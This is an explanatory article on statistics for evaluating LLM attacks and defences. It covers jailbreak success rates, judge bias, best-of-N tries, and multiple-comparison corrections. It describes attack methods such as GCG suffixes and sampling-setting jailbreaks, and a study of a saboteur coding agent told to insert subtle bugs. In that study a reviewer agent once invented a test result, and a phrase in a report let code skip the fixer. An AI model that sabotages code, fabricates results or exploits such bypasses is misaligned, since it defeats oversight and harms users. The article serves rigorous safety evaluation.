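A rejection then supports the claim that the shift is larger than $\epsilon$, which is stronger than what an ordinary small p-value supports. Failing to reject does not show that the shift is smaller. If the stakes in the example can't exceed 0.2 in size, the distance is 0.4 × (0.15 − 0.05), or 0.04, but the auditor's wealth grows only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.025. For a tolerance between 0.025 and 0.04, the shift is too large, but she tends to lose money and will usually never detect it. Richter and colleagues' proof that the test eventually detects every excessive shift assumes a condition on how fast her wealth grows, and this example violates it.

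They first set $\epsilon$ to zero and tested for any change in toxicity. They fine-tuned three models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning. For Llama, the test detected a change nearly 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, even in the versions closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for versions further from the original.

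When each original model was compared with itself using different random seeds, the false positive rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. Each model had only 24 of these comparisons, so a rate below 5% means at most one false positive. Even zero out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. The mathematical proof is therefore the reason to trust the false positive rate, and the experiment adds only a rough check that the software works.

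Richter and colleagues set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 0.0038, the distance they measured between ordinary Llama 3 and Llama 3 with different sampling settings, a change they regarded as harmless. The test then flagged all five versions of the model that they had trained on unrelated tasks. Training had made these versions more toxic. One, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, became more toxic than a version that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less.

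When Richter and colleagues raised the tolerance towards the true distance, the detection rate fell, as expected from the example above. At two settings beyond the estimated true distance for one model, the test still rejected in 3 of 24 runs (12.5%). At a 5% false positive rate, the probability of three or more false positives in 24 runs is about 12%, so the result is not alarming. Richter and colleagues put the chance at no more than 8.6%, but that is the probability of exactly three. The true distance was also only an estimate, so some of the rejections may have been correct.

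For translation, the tolerance was 0.0072, the estimated distance produced by adding worked examples to Llama 3's prompts. The test then compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a model trained for many languages. Aya's average score on a standard measure of translation quality was 0.297, against 0.168 for Llama. In nearly all of 32 runs, the test detected the difference after 100 prompts.

The procedure needs only two streams of scores, so a tester could also use it to compare one model with and without a suffix, adding prompts until the evidence was strong enough. The result would still depend on the scoring function, and Richter and colleagues note that nobody yet has a reliable score for behaviours such as deception. They also warn that the test isn't designed for isolated changes such as a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If no prompt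 in the audit contains the trigger, the two models' scores can have identical distributions no matter how many prompts the tester adds.

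## How a significant p-value can mislead about an attack

Papers on attacks rarely include a hypothesis test. Machado and colleagues, the IBM team that switched parts of a prompt on and off, examined 40 papers on the safety of language models and found that four (10%) used statistical methods. Two of the four report precision and recall, which describe how accurately a classifier labels things. One measures agreement between annotators, and one uses a Wilcoxon test to look for leaks of private data. Machado and colleagues note that a rigorous count would exclude the last two, leaving about 5%. On this description, none of the 40 papers tested whether an attack success rate had changed.

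*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. When so few papers report statistics, one with a p-value looks careful, and readers may trust it more than they should. Even a correctly calculated p-value can give a false impression of an attack, for example because of the sample size or the way the researchers counted successes.

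### Small effects in large samples

Suppose answers to prompts with a suffix score higher than answers to plain prompts 52% of the time, a probability of superiority of 0.52. The table shows the Mann-Whitney U test results for this suffix at two sample sizes, with a much stronger suffix for comparison. The intervals are approximate and use the standard error from the test.

| Outputs per group | Probability of superiority | 95% interval | p-value |
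|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.560 to 0.720 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.495 to 0.545 | 0.12 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.509 to 0.531 | 0.0005 |

The first and last rows have almost the same p-value, but the first suffix moves the probability seven times as far from one half.

The problem becomes serious when researchers treat the p-value itself as a measurement. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *DHP Benchmark*, wanted to measure how well language models judge the quality of writing. They damaged texts on purpose, for example by adding typing errors or shuffling sentences, and asked each model to rate the original and the damaged version separately. They compared the ratings with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test and turned the p-value into a "discernment score",

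$$D = \log_{0.05}(p)$$

which equals 1 when p is 0.05 and rises as p falls. They take a score below 1 to suggest that the model fails to discern the damage.

The score $D$ depends on the number of texts. Suppose a model's ratings of 100 texts put the test statistic 2.5 standard deviations from its null mean. The p-value is 0.006 and $D$ is 1.7. With 400 similar texts, the same model would be expected to reach 5 standard deviations and a $D$ of 5.0. With 25 texts, it would be expected to reach 1.25 standard deviations and a $D$ of 0.75, and would appear to lack discernment. Wang and colleagues used 100 texts from every dataset, so differences in sample size don't affect their comparisons between models on the same dataset. But if they had used a different number, a model would need a different level of ability to reach a $D$ of 1, the threshold that separates competent judges from incompetent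 ones.

Their method of combining p-values adds a second distortion. Some tasks have several ratings per text, such as fluency and coherence, and each produces its own p-value. The unweighted formula in the paper is

$$p = \frac{1}{\sum_j 1/p_j}$$

A true harmonic mean has the number of p-values in the numerator, but the printed formula has 1, so it turns four nonsignificant p-values of 0.2 into 0.05. With four ratings, the error adds 0.46 to every score. The version weighted by expert opinion doesn't have this error because its weights sum to 1. Wang and colleagues take large gaps between the two versions as a sign that a model misunderstands the ratings, but the missing factor would produce part of any such gap.

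A direct measure would have been the share of texts on which the model rated the original higher, counting ties as half. Using more texts would make the estimate of that share more precise without systematically raising or lowering it.

For an attack, the effect size is the change in success rate or the probability of superiority, reported with a confidence interval. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends confidence intervals because they show the possible size of an effect and the uncertainty about it. It also recommends calculating in advance how many cases are needed to detect a difference that matters in practice, though it notes that for many measures nobody has yet settled what that difference is.

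The primer describes bootstrapping (resampling the data) as a common way to get an interval. Arawjo tested this in simulations of small evaluations and strongly advises against it below 100 items, because most bootstrap intervals were too narrow. On paired yes/no data, none of the bootstrap methods reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. Arawjo recommends a formula by Bonett and Price for such data. Take the earlier example of 100 requests, where a suffix turned 12 refusals into compliance and 2 the other way. The method adds one to each of those counts and two to the total, which gives rates of 13/102 and 3/102. The interval is then

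$$\frac{13-3}{102} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{102}\left[\frac{16}{102} - \left(\frac{10}{102}\right)^2\right]}$$

or about 2 to 17 percentage points. The p-value of 0.013 for the same data gives no hint that the effect could be as small as 2 points.

### Many tests and two corrections

If a tester runs 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level and none of the perturbations changes the model's outputs, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

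The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests and a 5% level, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at or below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the individual tests' chances, so it stays at or below 5% even if the tests aren't independent.

The *Holm correction* gives the same guarantee and rejects at least as many null hypotheses. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19, the third with 0.05/18 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose that $k$ of the null hypotheses are true. Just before the procedure first rejects one of these, none of the $k$ has been rejected yet, so the threshold is at most $0.05/k$. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the $k$ p-values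 from perturbations that have no effect to fall below $0.05/k$, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The three main tables in Machado and colleagues' paper contain 20 p-values, and 18 of them are below 0.05. Fifteen remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, and all 18 do after a Holm correction. The two corrections give different results only for the three largest of those 18 p-values.

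| Place in order | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.0083 |
| 16 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 17 | 0.007 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| 18 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0167 |
| 19 | 0.39 | 0.0025 | 0.0250 |

Holm's correction is less strict here because so many of the effects are clear. Once it has rejected 15 null hypotheses, only five remain that could produce a false positive.

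For both corrections, the tester must choose the *family*, the set of tests across which she wants to limit false positives. The 20 tests above all use one attack, but the team tried four. Four attacks, three prompt additions and seven models would make 84 comparisons with the first judge alone. The Bonferroni threshold would then be about 0.0006, and only 12 of the 20 results would remain significant.

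Which tests belong in the same family for correction depends on the claim. Machado and colleagues started from the hypothesis that ASR doesn't vary with the prompt. Any one of their tests could have rejected it, so they all belong in one family. The smallest p-value is about $10^{-209}$, so the rejection survives correction. For a reader who only wants to know whether the safety instruction affects Llama 2, the p-value is 0.01, and whether that is significant depends on the correction and the family.

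*NIC-RobustBench* (Bychkov, Abud and colleagues, 2026) states how many tests it corrects for. The paper attacks programs that use neural networks to compress images, and compares 13 of them at two compression ratios each, which makes 26 versions. It tests every version against every other with a one-sided signed-rank test and applies a Bonferroni correction for 26 × 26 = 676 tests, which gives a significance threshold of about 0.00007. (Correcting for 650 would have been enough, because no version is compared with itself.) The correction limits false positives that come from running many tests, but it can't fix a faulty test. For example, if each image counted once for every attack on it, the observations within each test would not be independent.

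The Bonferroni correction can be needlessly strict when the tests are strongly correlated, as they are when every comparison uses the same prompts. Arawjo gives the example of a grid of eight models and five prompts, which produces 780 pairwise comparisons. For such cases, Arawjo recommends methods that use more information, such as the Romano-Wolf procedure. It resamples the data to estimate how large the largest test statistic tends to be when there are no real differences, which accounts for the correlation between tests. Arawjo advises using it only with at least 30 items.

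Shaffer's procedure, which Arawjo also recommends, instead uses the logical relations between the comparisons. If systems A, B and C are not all the same, at most one of the three pairs can be the same. So once one comparison is significant, the other two need no further correction. But this reasoning fails if "the same" means only that neither system tends to outscore the other. A can tie with B, and B with C, while A still tends to outscore C, for the same reason that one suffix can beat a second, the second can beat a third, and the third can beat the first.

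### Choosing the best attack

Researchers often try many perturbations and report only the one that worked best. Suppose a tester tries 20 useless suffixes on the same 100 requests, runs a one-sided test on each and reports only the best result. If the tests are independent, she has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05, and her readers, who see only one test, don't know to correct for the other 19. If she compares all 20 suffixes with a single batch of answers generated without a suffix, the tests are correlated and the chance falls to about one in three, still far above 5%.

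Picking the best of several suffixes also inflates the measured effect. If a chatbot complies with 20% of requests whatever the suffix, and each of 20 suffixes is tested on 100 requests, the best one will show a success rate of about 28% on average.

The tester can solve both problems by picking the winning suffix on one set of requests and then testing it once on requests that played no part in the choice. She needs no correction because she runs only one test, and the new estimate isn't inflated. Bonferroni would also control the false positives, but she would have to know how many suffixes she had tried. That is hard when an attack searches automatically. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), for example, changes its suffix over hundreds of steps and considers many candidates along the way.

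Chouldechova and colleagues define a jailbreaking method as one that produces altered prompts from a model, a set of prompts and a judge, each of which may or may not be the one researchers later use to calculate the ASR. Testing on fresh prompts removes only the overlap in prompts. If the search used the same judge that later counts the successes, the altered prompts may exploit that judge's errors, and the attack will keep doing so on new requests. Only a different judge or human reviewers can reveal this.

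Some attackers search for a suffix tailored to each request. The test then evaluates the search method, so the tester has to rerun the whole search for every request in the second set.

A tester can also get a misleading p-value by choosing when to stop. If she runs a test after each of five equal batches of answers and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, a suffix with no effect will appear significant about 14% of the time. With ten batches the figure is 19%, and with no limit she is certain to get a significant result eventually. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of prompts before starting. If she wants to be able to stop early, she can use a stricter threshold for each test (about 0.016 for five tests) or a sequential method such as the betting test that Richter and colleagues adapted.

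### Rates that count different things

The errors so far concern chance, but Chouldechova and colleagues worry more about comparisons that would mislead even with unlimited data. They distinguish an *estimate*, such as an observed ASR of 65%, from its *estimand*, the underlying quantity it estimates. A claim that one attack is better than another is a claim about estimands. It is sound only if the estimands are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the ASRs measure them accurately, which they call measurement validity.

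Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. The difference might be highly significant, but no doctor would accept it as evidence for the new treatment.

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues compared GCG with their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat. Their attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model samples its answers. They reported success rates of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG, but they sampled only one answer per request for GCG. For their own attack, they sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and chose the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. They counted the request as a success if the judge agreed that this answer was harmful.

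If each answer to a request has a probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $N$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p$ at 1%, this gives the 63% for 100 tries mentioned earlier, and 98% for 392. If a tester compared one plain answer per request with the best of 100 plain answers on 520 requests, the p-value would be below $10^{-90}$ even without an attack. The two rates would really differ, but because of the number of tries.

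The effect of repeated tries also depends on how the success rate varies across requests. If each try has a 20% chance of success on every request, 49 tries will succeed on nearly all of them. The average is also 20% if a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, but then 49 tries will still succeed on only 20%. This explains why, in Chouldechova and colleagues' temperature experiments, the success rate over 49 tries rose while the rate for a single try barely changed over most of the range. They conclude that the settings alone don't make the model more vulnerable on average, and that the gain comes from combining varied answers with many tries.

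Chouldechova and colleagues tested how repeating unaltered requests compares with published attacks. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing each method about 50 tries per request but the unaltered requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unaltered requests succeeded 31% of the time, the best attack 88%, and most of the other attacks less than 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each at a high temperature, the success rate was 83%.

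The two judges differed, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, and with 160 requests the 83% is uncertain by about six points either way. The temperature of 2.0 was also higher than most users would choose. Still, much of these attacks' apparent advantage over the plain requests may have come from the extra tries.

Best-of-N rates are still meaningful, because a real attacker can ask a hundred times. If one answer in a hundred is harmful, the 63% describes a real danger. The comparison just has to give both sides the same number of tries. To compare GCG with the sampling attack, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its search works.

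### Errors by the judge

Even with equal tries, the judge may treat the two conditions differently. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected ASR is then

$$\mathrm{E(ASR)} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR in both conditions, the expected difference in measured ASR is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. The judge's errors therefore shrink the expected difference and reduce the test's power, but they don't create an expected difference when the true difference is zero.

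If a judge's error rates differ between two systems, a test can find a significant difference even when the true attack success rates (ASRs) are the same. In the earlier example, both systems have a true ASR of 50%. The judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on one system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the other, so the expected measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. With 200 answers from each system, an ordinary test would find a significant difference about 80% of the time. With 1,000 from each, it would almost always find one. Larger samples make this error more likely because they make the test better at detecting the judge's bias.

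Such differences are likely between an attacked and an unattacked model. Suffixes made of odd characters can make a model ramble, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that judges wrongly label some rambling answers as compliant. They also cite a case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models by attack success rate. A rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

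*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with the majority vote of human labellers on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers (its recall), and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general chat models used as judges had precision between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of the measured attack success rate to the true one. On these answers, the rate measured by the classifier would be about 1.17 times the true rate, and the rate measured by the chat model with the lowest recall would be less than a tenth of the true rate.

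Gao recommends that papers publish the judge's precision and recall on a sample labelled by people, along with an ASR corrected for precision. That correction removes false alarms but not missed successes, so it would do little for a judge that misses 94% of them. Solving the formula above for the true rate handles both kinds of error:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

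The tester needs the judge's error rates for each condition separately. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges across different attacks, target models and kinds of harm, and found that a judge that scores well in validation on ordinary harmful text may not do as well on answers produced under attack. An attack's effect on the judge also depended on the target model.

Researchers often justify using a judge by reporting its high agreement with human raters. Arawjo simulated experiments with no real difference between conditions and found that high agreement is poor protection against false positives. For scores on a scale like 1 to 5, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90 on several standard measures, a level often called "almost perfect". The rate returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. For yes/no labels, higher agreement lowered the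 false positive rate, but not all the way to 5%.

This probably happens because overall agreement mixes two kinds of error. Random errors make small differences harder to detect, while a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, creates false ones. A judge with a slight bias and little random error agrees closely with people, but a test can easily detect its bias. How often this happens outside simulations depends on how biased real judges are. Arawjo also shows one real judge with "substantial agreement" producing a spurious finding.

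Arawjo favours *prediction-powered inference* as a remedy. The tester has people label a random sample of the answers in each condition, measures how much the judge's average on that sample differs from theirs, and subtracts the difference from the judge's average over all the answers. In the example above, the tester would find that the judge scores the first system 4 points too low and the second 10 points too high. Both corrected rates would be near 50%, with wider intervals because there are few human labels.

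Arawjo extended this method to nine standard tests, including the Mann-Whitney U test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. In simulations with many kinds of biased judge, their false positive rates stayed close to 5%. The method requires a truly random sample for labelling, and the software refuses to run with fewer than 15 human labels. The gain over using the human labels alone depends on the squared correlation $\rho^2$ between the judge's scores and people's. With $n$ labelled answers out of $N$, the labels are worth about

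$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}$$

times their number. If $\rho^2$ is 0.4 and people label a tenth of the answers, 50 labels do the work of 78. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile from about that correlation upwards and too poor to use if $\rho^2$ is below 0.2.

### A control for the attack

A comparison of attacked and plain prompts only tests whether the attack changed anything. Most papers on attacks also claim that the attack works because of its design. But an optimised suffix also makes the prompt longer and adds strange characters, as a random suffix would. To support the claim about design, the tester needs a control perturbation that resembles the attack in size and form but lacks the feature that supposedly makes it work.

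If an optimised suffix has a significant effect and a random suffix doesn't, it doesn't follow that the two suffixes differ significantly from each other. Suppose 200 different requests go to the chatbot in each of three conditions. It complies with 20% of the plain requests, 27% of those with a random suffix and 30% of those with the optimised one. The optimised suffix differs significantly from no suffix (p = 0.02), and the random suffix doesn't (p = 0.10). Testing whether optimisation made a difference requires comparing the two suffixes directly, which gives p = 0.51.

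The control should match the attack in everything except the ingredient under test. For a 20-token optimised suffix, the control could be 20 random tokens. One attack in Machado and colleagues' study claims that the user is a difficult person who will die unless the chatbot answers. Comparing it with a neutral introduction of the same length would show whether the emotional pressure matters. For best-of-N attacks, Chouldechova and colleagues propose repeated sampling of the plain request as the basic control. A control that is harder to beat applies a random alteration at every try.

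A good control also offsets some of the judge's errors. If strange characters make a model ramble and the judge labels rambling as compliance, a random suffix will cause some of the same errors. These will partly cancel when the attack is compared with the control, but errors that only the attack causes will remain.

A security team may not need this control if it only wants to know whether a particular suffix makes its product less safe. For that, comparing against the plain prompt is enough, regardless of how the suffix works.

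### Where to set the threshold

Some researchers would reduce false positives by replacing the 0.05 threshold with a stricter one, such as 0.005. In the earlier example of 1,000 suffixes, of which 50 work, tests with 80% power at the 0.05 level detect 40 working suffixes and produce about 48 false positives. At 0.005, the false positives drop to about 5. But with the same amount of data, power also drops to about 50%, so the tester finds only about 25 of the 50 working suffixes. Restoring the power to 80% takes about 70% more data.

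Whether that is a good trade depends on how the result will be used. A company screening for weaknesses may prefer a lenient threshold, because missing a working attack could do more harm than investigating a useless one, and a second test on fresh prompts will rule out most false alarms. A stricter threshold makes more sense for a paper that announces a new kind of attack. No threshold corrects for unequal numbers of tries or a biased judge, since these can push a p-value below any level.

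In their 2016 statement for the American Statistical Association, Wasserstein and Lazar advise against basing a scientific conclusion or a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. They also ask researchers to disclose all the analyses they ran, because reporting only the ones with small p-values makes those values essentially impossible to interpret.

Researchers also sometimes confuse significance thresholds with confidence intervals. Machado and colleagues label a column of p-values "CI = 95%" and describe their test as having a confidence interval of 95%, evidently meaning a significance level of 0.05. A confidence interval is a range of values for the effect, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. Their tables contain no such intervals. For Llama 2, whose ASR was 22% with the safety instruction and 31% without it, an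 unpaired 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 14 percentage points. This range shows how large the effect might be, which a p-value of 0.01 does not.

### Tests or intervals

Critics of hypothesis tests would drop the p-value altogether, partly because people often misread it and partly because a threshold reduces graded evidence to a yes-or-no result. Arawjo largely agrees. The paper's accompanying software puts effect sizes and intervals first and lets users turn p-values off. Arawjo keeps p-values available mainly because journals and conferences expect them.

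There are better reasons than convention to keep significance tests. Few papers on attacks report them, so readers often can't tell whether a gap between two success rates exceeds ordinary variation. In their discussion of medical trials, Chouldechova and colleagues treat a hypothesis test as the minimum for a claim that goes beyond the cases observed, even though they are mainly concerned with errors that no test can catch. The null hypothesis is also more plausible for attacks than in many other fields. Two medical treatments almost always differ at least slightly, but a suffix that a program strips out before the model reads the prompt has no effect at all, and a permutation test is designed for exactly that possibility. Finally, a team that must either release a model or hold it back needs a rule, and a rule written before the data arrive is harder to adjust to suit the results.

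Confidence intervals have the same problems as those described above. A 95% interval for the best of 20 useless suffixes will exclude zero far too often, and an interval around a biased judge's ASR will be centred on the wrong value. Not every finding about an attack needs a p-value or an interval, since one harmful answer is enough to prove that a model can give one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much of the work on attacks looks for examples of bad behaviour and doesn't try to measure how common it is.

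When a tester does claim a rate, she can put the p-value beside the facts that readers need to interpret it. For the 100 requests discussed earlier, but with a random string in place of the plain prompt, the result might read:

"The chatbot complied with 40 of 100 harmful requests when the prompt ended in the suffix and 30 when it ended in a random string of the same length (difference 10 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 2 to 17). The requests were drawn at random from a pool of 5,000, and none had been used to choose the suffix. Each request had one attempt per condition, and two human raters judged the responses without knowing which condition they came from. With the suffix, 12 requests changed from refusal to compliance and 2 from compliance to refusal (exact McNemar test, p = 0.013). This was the only test planned or run."

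## What a non-significant result says about robustness

When a test compares a model's outputs with and without an attack, a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test detected no change. The attack may do nothing, or it may have an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. The result therefore doesn't show that the model is robust, although developers often report it that way when they want to show that an attack fails or that a defence stops it.

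Medical researchers have long made the same mistake, and it is common in psychology too. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticise a trial whose researchers concluded that removing the adenoids is not effective against repeated ear infections, even though the 95% confidence interval included an 18-point reduction in risk. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles. They estimated that 76% to 85% of psychology articles that discuss a non-significant finding treat it as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that the effect exists and the study missed it.

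### A saboteur in a team of coding agents

*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for teams of language models that write software in sequence. Three agents plan the program, an engineer writes it and a reviewer checks it. In the malicious condition, the engineer had instructions to insert subtle bugs. In the basic workflow, no agent acts on the review, so the engineer's code is final. In the defended workflow, the reviewer can send the code to a fixer, which rewrites it.

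Ten models, with 0.27 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted the 164 HumanEval programming problems, and each model filled every role in its own workflow. Sabotage cut the largest Qwen model's pass rate from 97.6% to 43.9% without the fixer, but only to 97.0% with it. McAllister and colleagues ran a McNemar test for each model, with a Holm correction, and found no significant damage in any workflow defended by the fixer. They concluded that the fixer "neutralizes the attack in a statistical sense".

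The table shows results with the study's simplified prompts for the five models in which sabotage caused significant damage without the fixer. The intervals, which are not in the paper, come from the Bonett and Price formula for paired data.

| Model | Drop without fixer (points) | Drop with fixer (points) | Problems broken / repaired, with fixer | p, uncorrected | 95% interval for the drop with fixer |
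|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.9 | 3.7 | 6 / 0 | 0.031 | 0.3 to 6.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.4 | 4.9 | 11 / 3 | 0.057 | 0.2 to 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8 | 2.4 | 6 / 2 | 0.29 | −1.3 to 6.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 20.7 | 0.6 | 1 / 0 | 1 | −1.4 to 2.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 53.7 | 0.6 | 1 / 0 | 1 | −1.4 to 2.6 |

The fixer clearly helped, and for the two Qwen models "neutralised" is close to the truth. For the Gemma models it is too strong. The data for the 12B model are compatible with a remaining loss of more than nine points. (The interval just excludes zero while the p-value is just above 0.05, because the exact McNemar test is slightly conservative.)

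The Holm correction also guards against the wrong error here. It reduces the risk of falsely claiming that an attack does damage, but McAllister and colleagues wanted to claim that it does none. Testing more models made it harder for any damage to count as significant. The result for Gemma 3 4B was significant before the correction but not after it.

Testing each model separately can also obscure a pattern across models. Among the four models with at least nine billion parameters, sabotage broke 19 correct solutions despite the fixer, while 5 solutions went from incorrect to correct. Two problems broke under both Gemma sizes, so the 19 broken solutions cover 17 distinct problems. A sign test that counts each problem once gives a p-value of at most 0.017. But this pooled test was not planned in advance, and with the study's other set of prompts, the same four models had 12 broken solutions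 and 13 that went from incorrect to correct. The remaining damage may depend on the prompts.

McAllister and colleagues examined the 19 failures. In seven, the reviewer approved faulty code, once after inventing a test result. In eleven, the reviewer flagged a problem but the fixer's version still failed. In the last, the reviewer found the bug, but its report happened to contain the phrase that made the software skip the fixer. A saboteur could learn to insert that phrase on purpose. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that the study's saboteur followed fixed instructions and could not adapt to the reviewer.

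### When there is nothing to detect

Sabotage did no significant damage to the other five models even without the fixer. The smallest Gemma model, for example, solved 9% of the problems whether or not its engineer was malicious. A defence can only be tested against an attack that works without it, so finding no significant damage with the fixer doesn't show whether the fixer protects these models.

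This is related to a *floor effect*, where success is so rare in both conditions that a test has little power to detect a difference. Suppose a chatbot complies with none of 100 harmful requests, and with 5 of them when a suffix is added. All five changes go in the same direction, but the exact McNemar test needs at least six such changes to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

A judge can create a floor by missing successful attacks. This may explain why only one of the two judges in the IBM experiments found that removing the safety instruction made Llama 3 more vulnerable. A tester can check that her experiment could have detected a change by including a *positive control*, such as an attack known to work on a similar model. She can also choose requests that the chatbot sometimes complies with.

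### Zero successes

When an attack never succeeds, the tester can still say how high its success rate might be. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of 100 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate is 2.95%. The *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, approximates this bound as $3/n$ for $n$ attempts. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

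Even with a success rate of 3%, the upper bound, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. This bound is valid only if the attempts are independent. If the tester sends ten requests ten times each, and each request either always works or never does, she has only ten independent observations and the bound is 26%. If the judge detects only half of the harmful answers, the bound of 3% becomes about 6%.

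### How large a change could the experiment miss?

Suppose a suffix makes a chatbot comply with an extra 10% of requests and never turns compliance into refusal. A tester tries it on 50 requests, once with the suffix and once without. She needs at least six changed outcomes for a significant McNemar test and expects five. The probability of six or more is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{50}{k}0.1^k\,0.9^{50-k} \approx 0.38$$

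So she would miss this suffix 62% of the time. With 100 requests, the power rises to 94%. If the suffix also turned some compliance into refusal, she would need more requests to reach the same power.

With 164 problems per model, the coding study could easily have missed a loss of about five percentage points. If sabotage broke an average of 11 problems in every 164 and repaired 3, an uncorrected exact McNemar test would detect the loss only about 49% of the time.

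The *minimum detectable change* is the smallest true change that a two-sided test at the 0.05 level would detect 80% of the time. It equals about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). With 100 requests of which 14% change outcome, the standard error of the difference is roughly $\sqrt{0.14/100}$, or 3.7 percentage points, so the minimum detectable change is about 10.5 points. Halving it takes four times as many requests. Testers should compare it with the smallest change that would matter, ideally before the experiment. Calculating power afterwards from the observed effect gives no information beyond the p-value.

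### Equivalence tests

An ordinary test can't provide evidence that a change is negligible, because it starts by assuming no change. The null hypothesis of an *equivalence test* is instead that the true change is at least as large as a margin the tester chooses. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure, called *two one-sided tests*. One test is for a fall at least as large as the margin, and the other is for a rise at least that large. The tester concludes equivalence only if both are rejected. At the 0.05 level, this happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

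Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and the observed rise in the attack success rate is 1 point.

| Standard error | Ordinary p-value | 90% interval | Larger of the two one-sided p-values | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.62 | −2.3 to 4.3 | 0.023 | Yes |
| 3 points | 0.74 | −3.9 to 5.9 | 0.091 | Not shown |

The ordinary test is non-significant in both experiments, but only the one with the lower p-value rules out a rise of 5 points.

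A change can also be statistically significant but negligible. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether language affects accuracy. The McNemar test found significant differences for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and all four results were within the benchmark's 10-point margin. Whether 4.8 points is negligible depends on how the model will be used.

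If only a rise in harmful answers matters, one of the two tests is enough. Equivalence tests also exist for ranks. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) offers an online calculator with one based on the Brunner-Munzel test, which could show, for instance, that the probability of superiority lies between 0.45 and 0.55. An equivalence test can't show that the effect is exactly zero. To weigh no effect against some effect, *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends likelihood ratios or Bayes factors, which compare how well the two hypotheses predict the data.

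Proving equivalence takes a lot of data. For a paired comparison in which a share $d$ of outcomes changes, with a true difference of zero and a margin of $m$, 80% power requires about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\, d}{m^2}$$

prompts. With 12% of outcomes changing and a margin of 2 points, that is about 2,570. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives 1,855 for the same case, because the formula there uses 0.842 in place of 1.282. That would be right for a single one-sided test. But both tests have to succeed, and with 1,855 prompts they would do so only about 60% of the time. Singh's published sample sizes are therefore all about 28% too small.

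The error doesn't affect Singh's audit of 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None of the claims stated a margin in advance, and ten gave no number, only words such as "negligible".

### Who sets the margin

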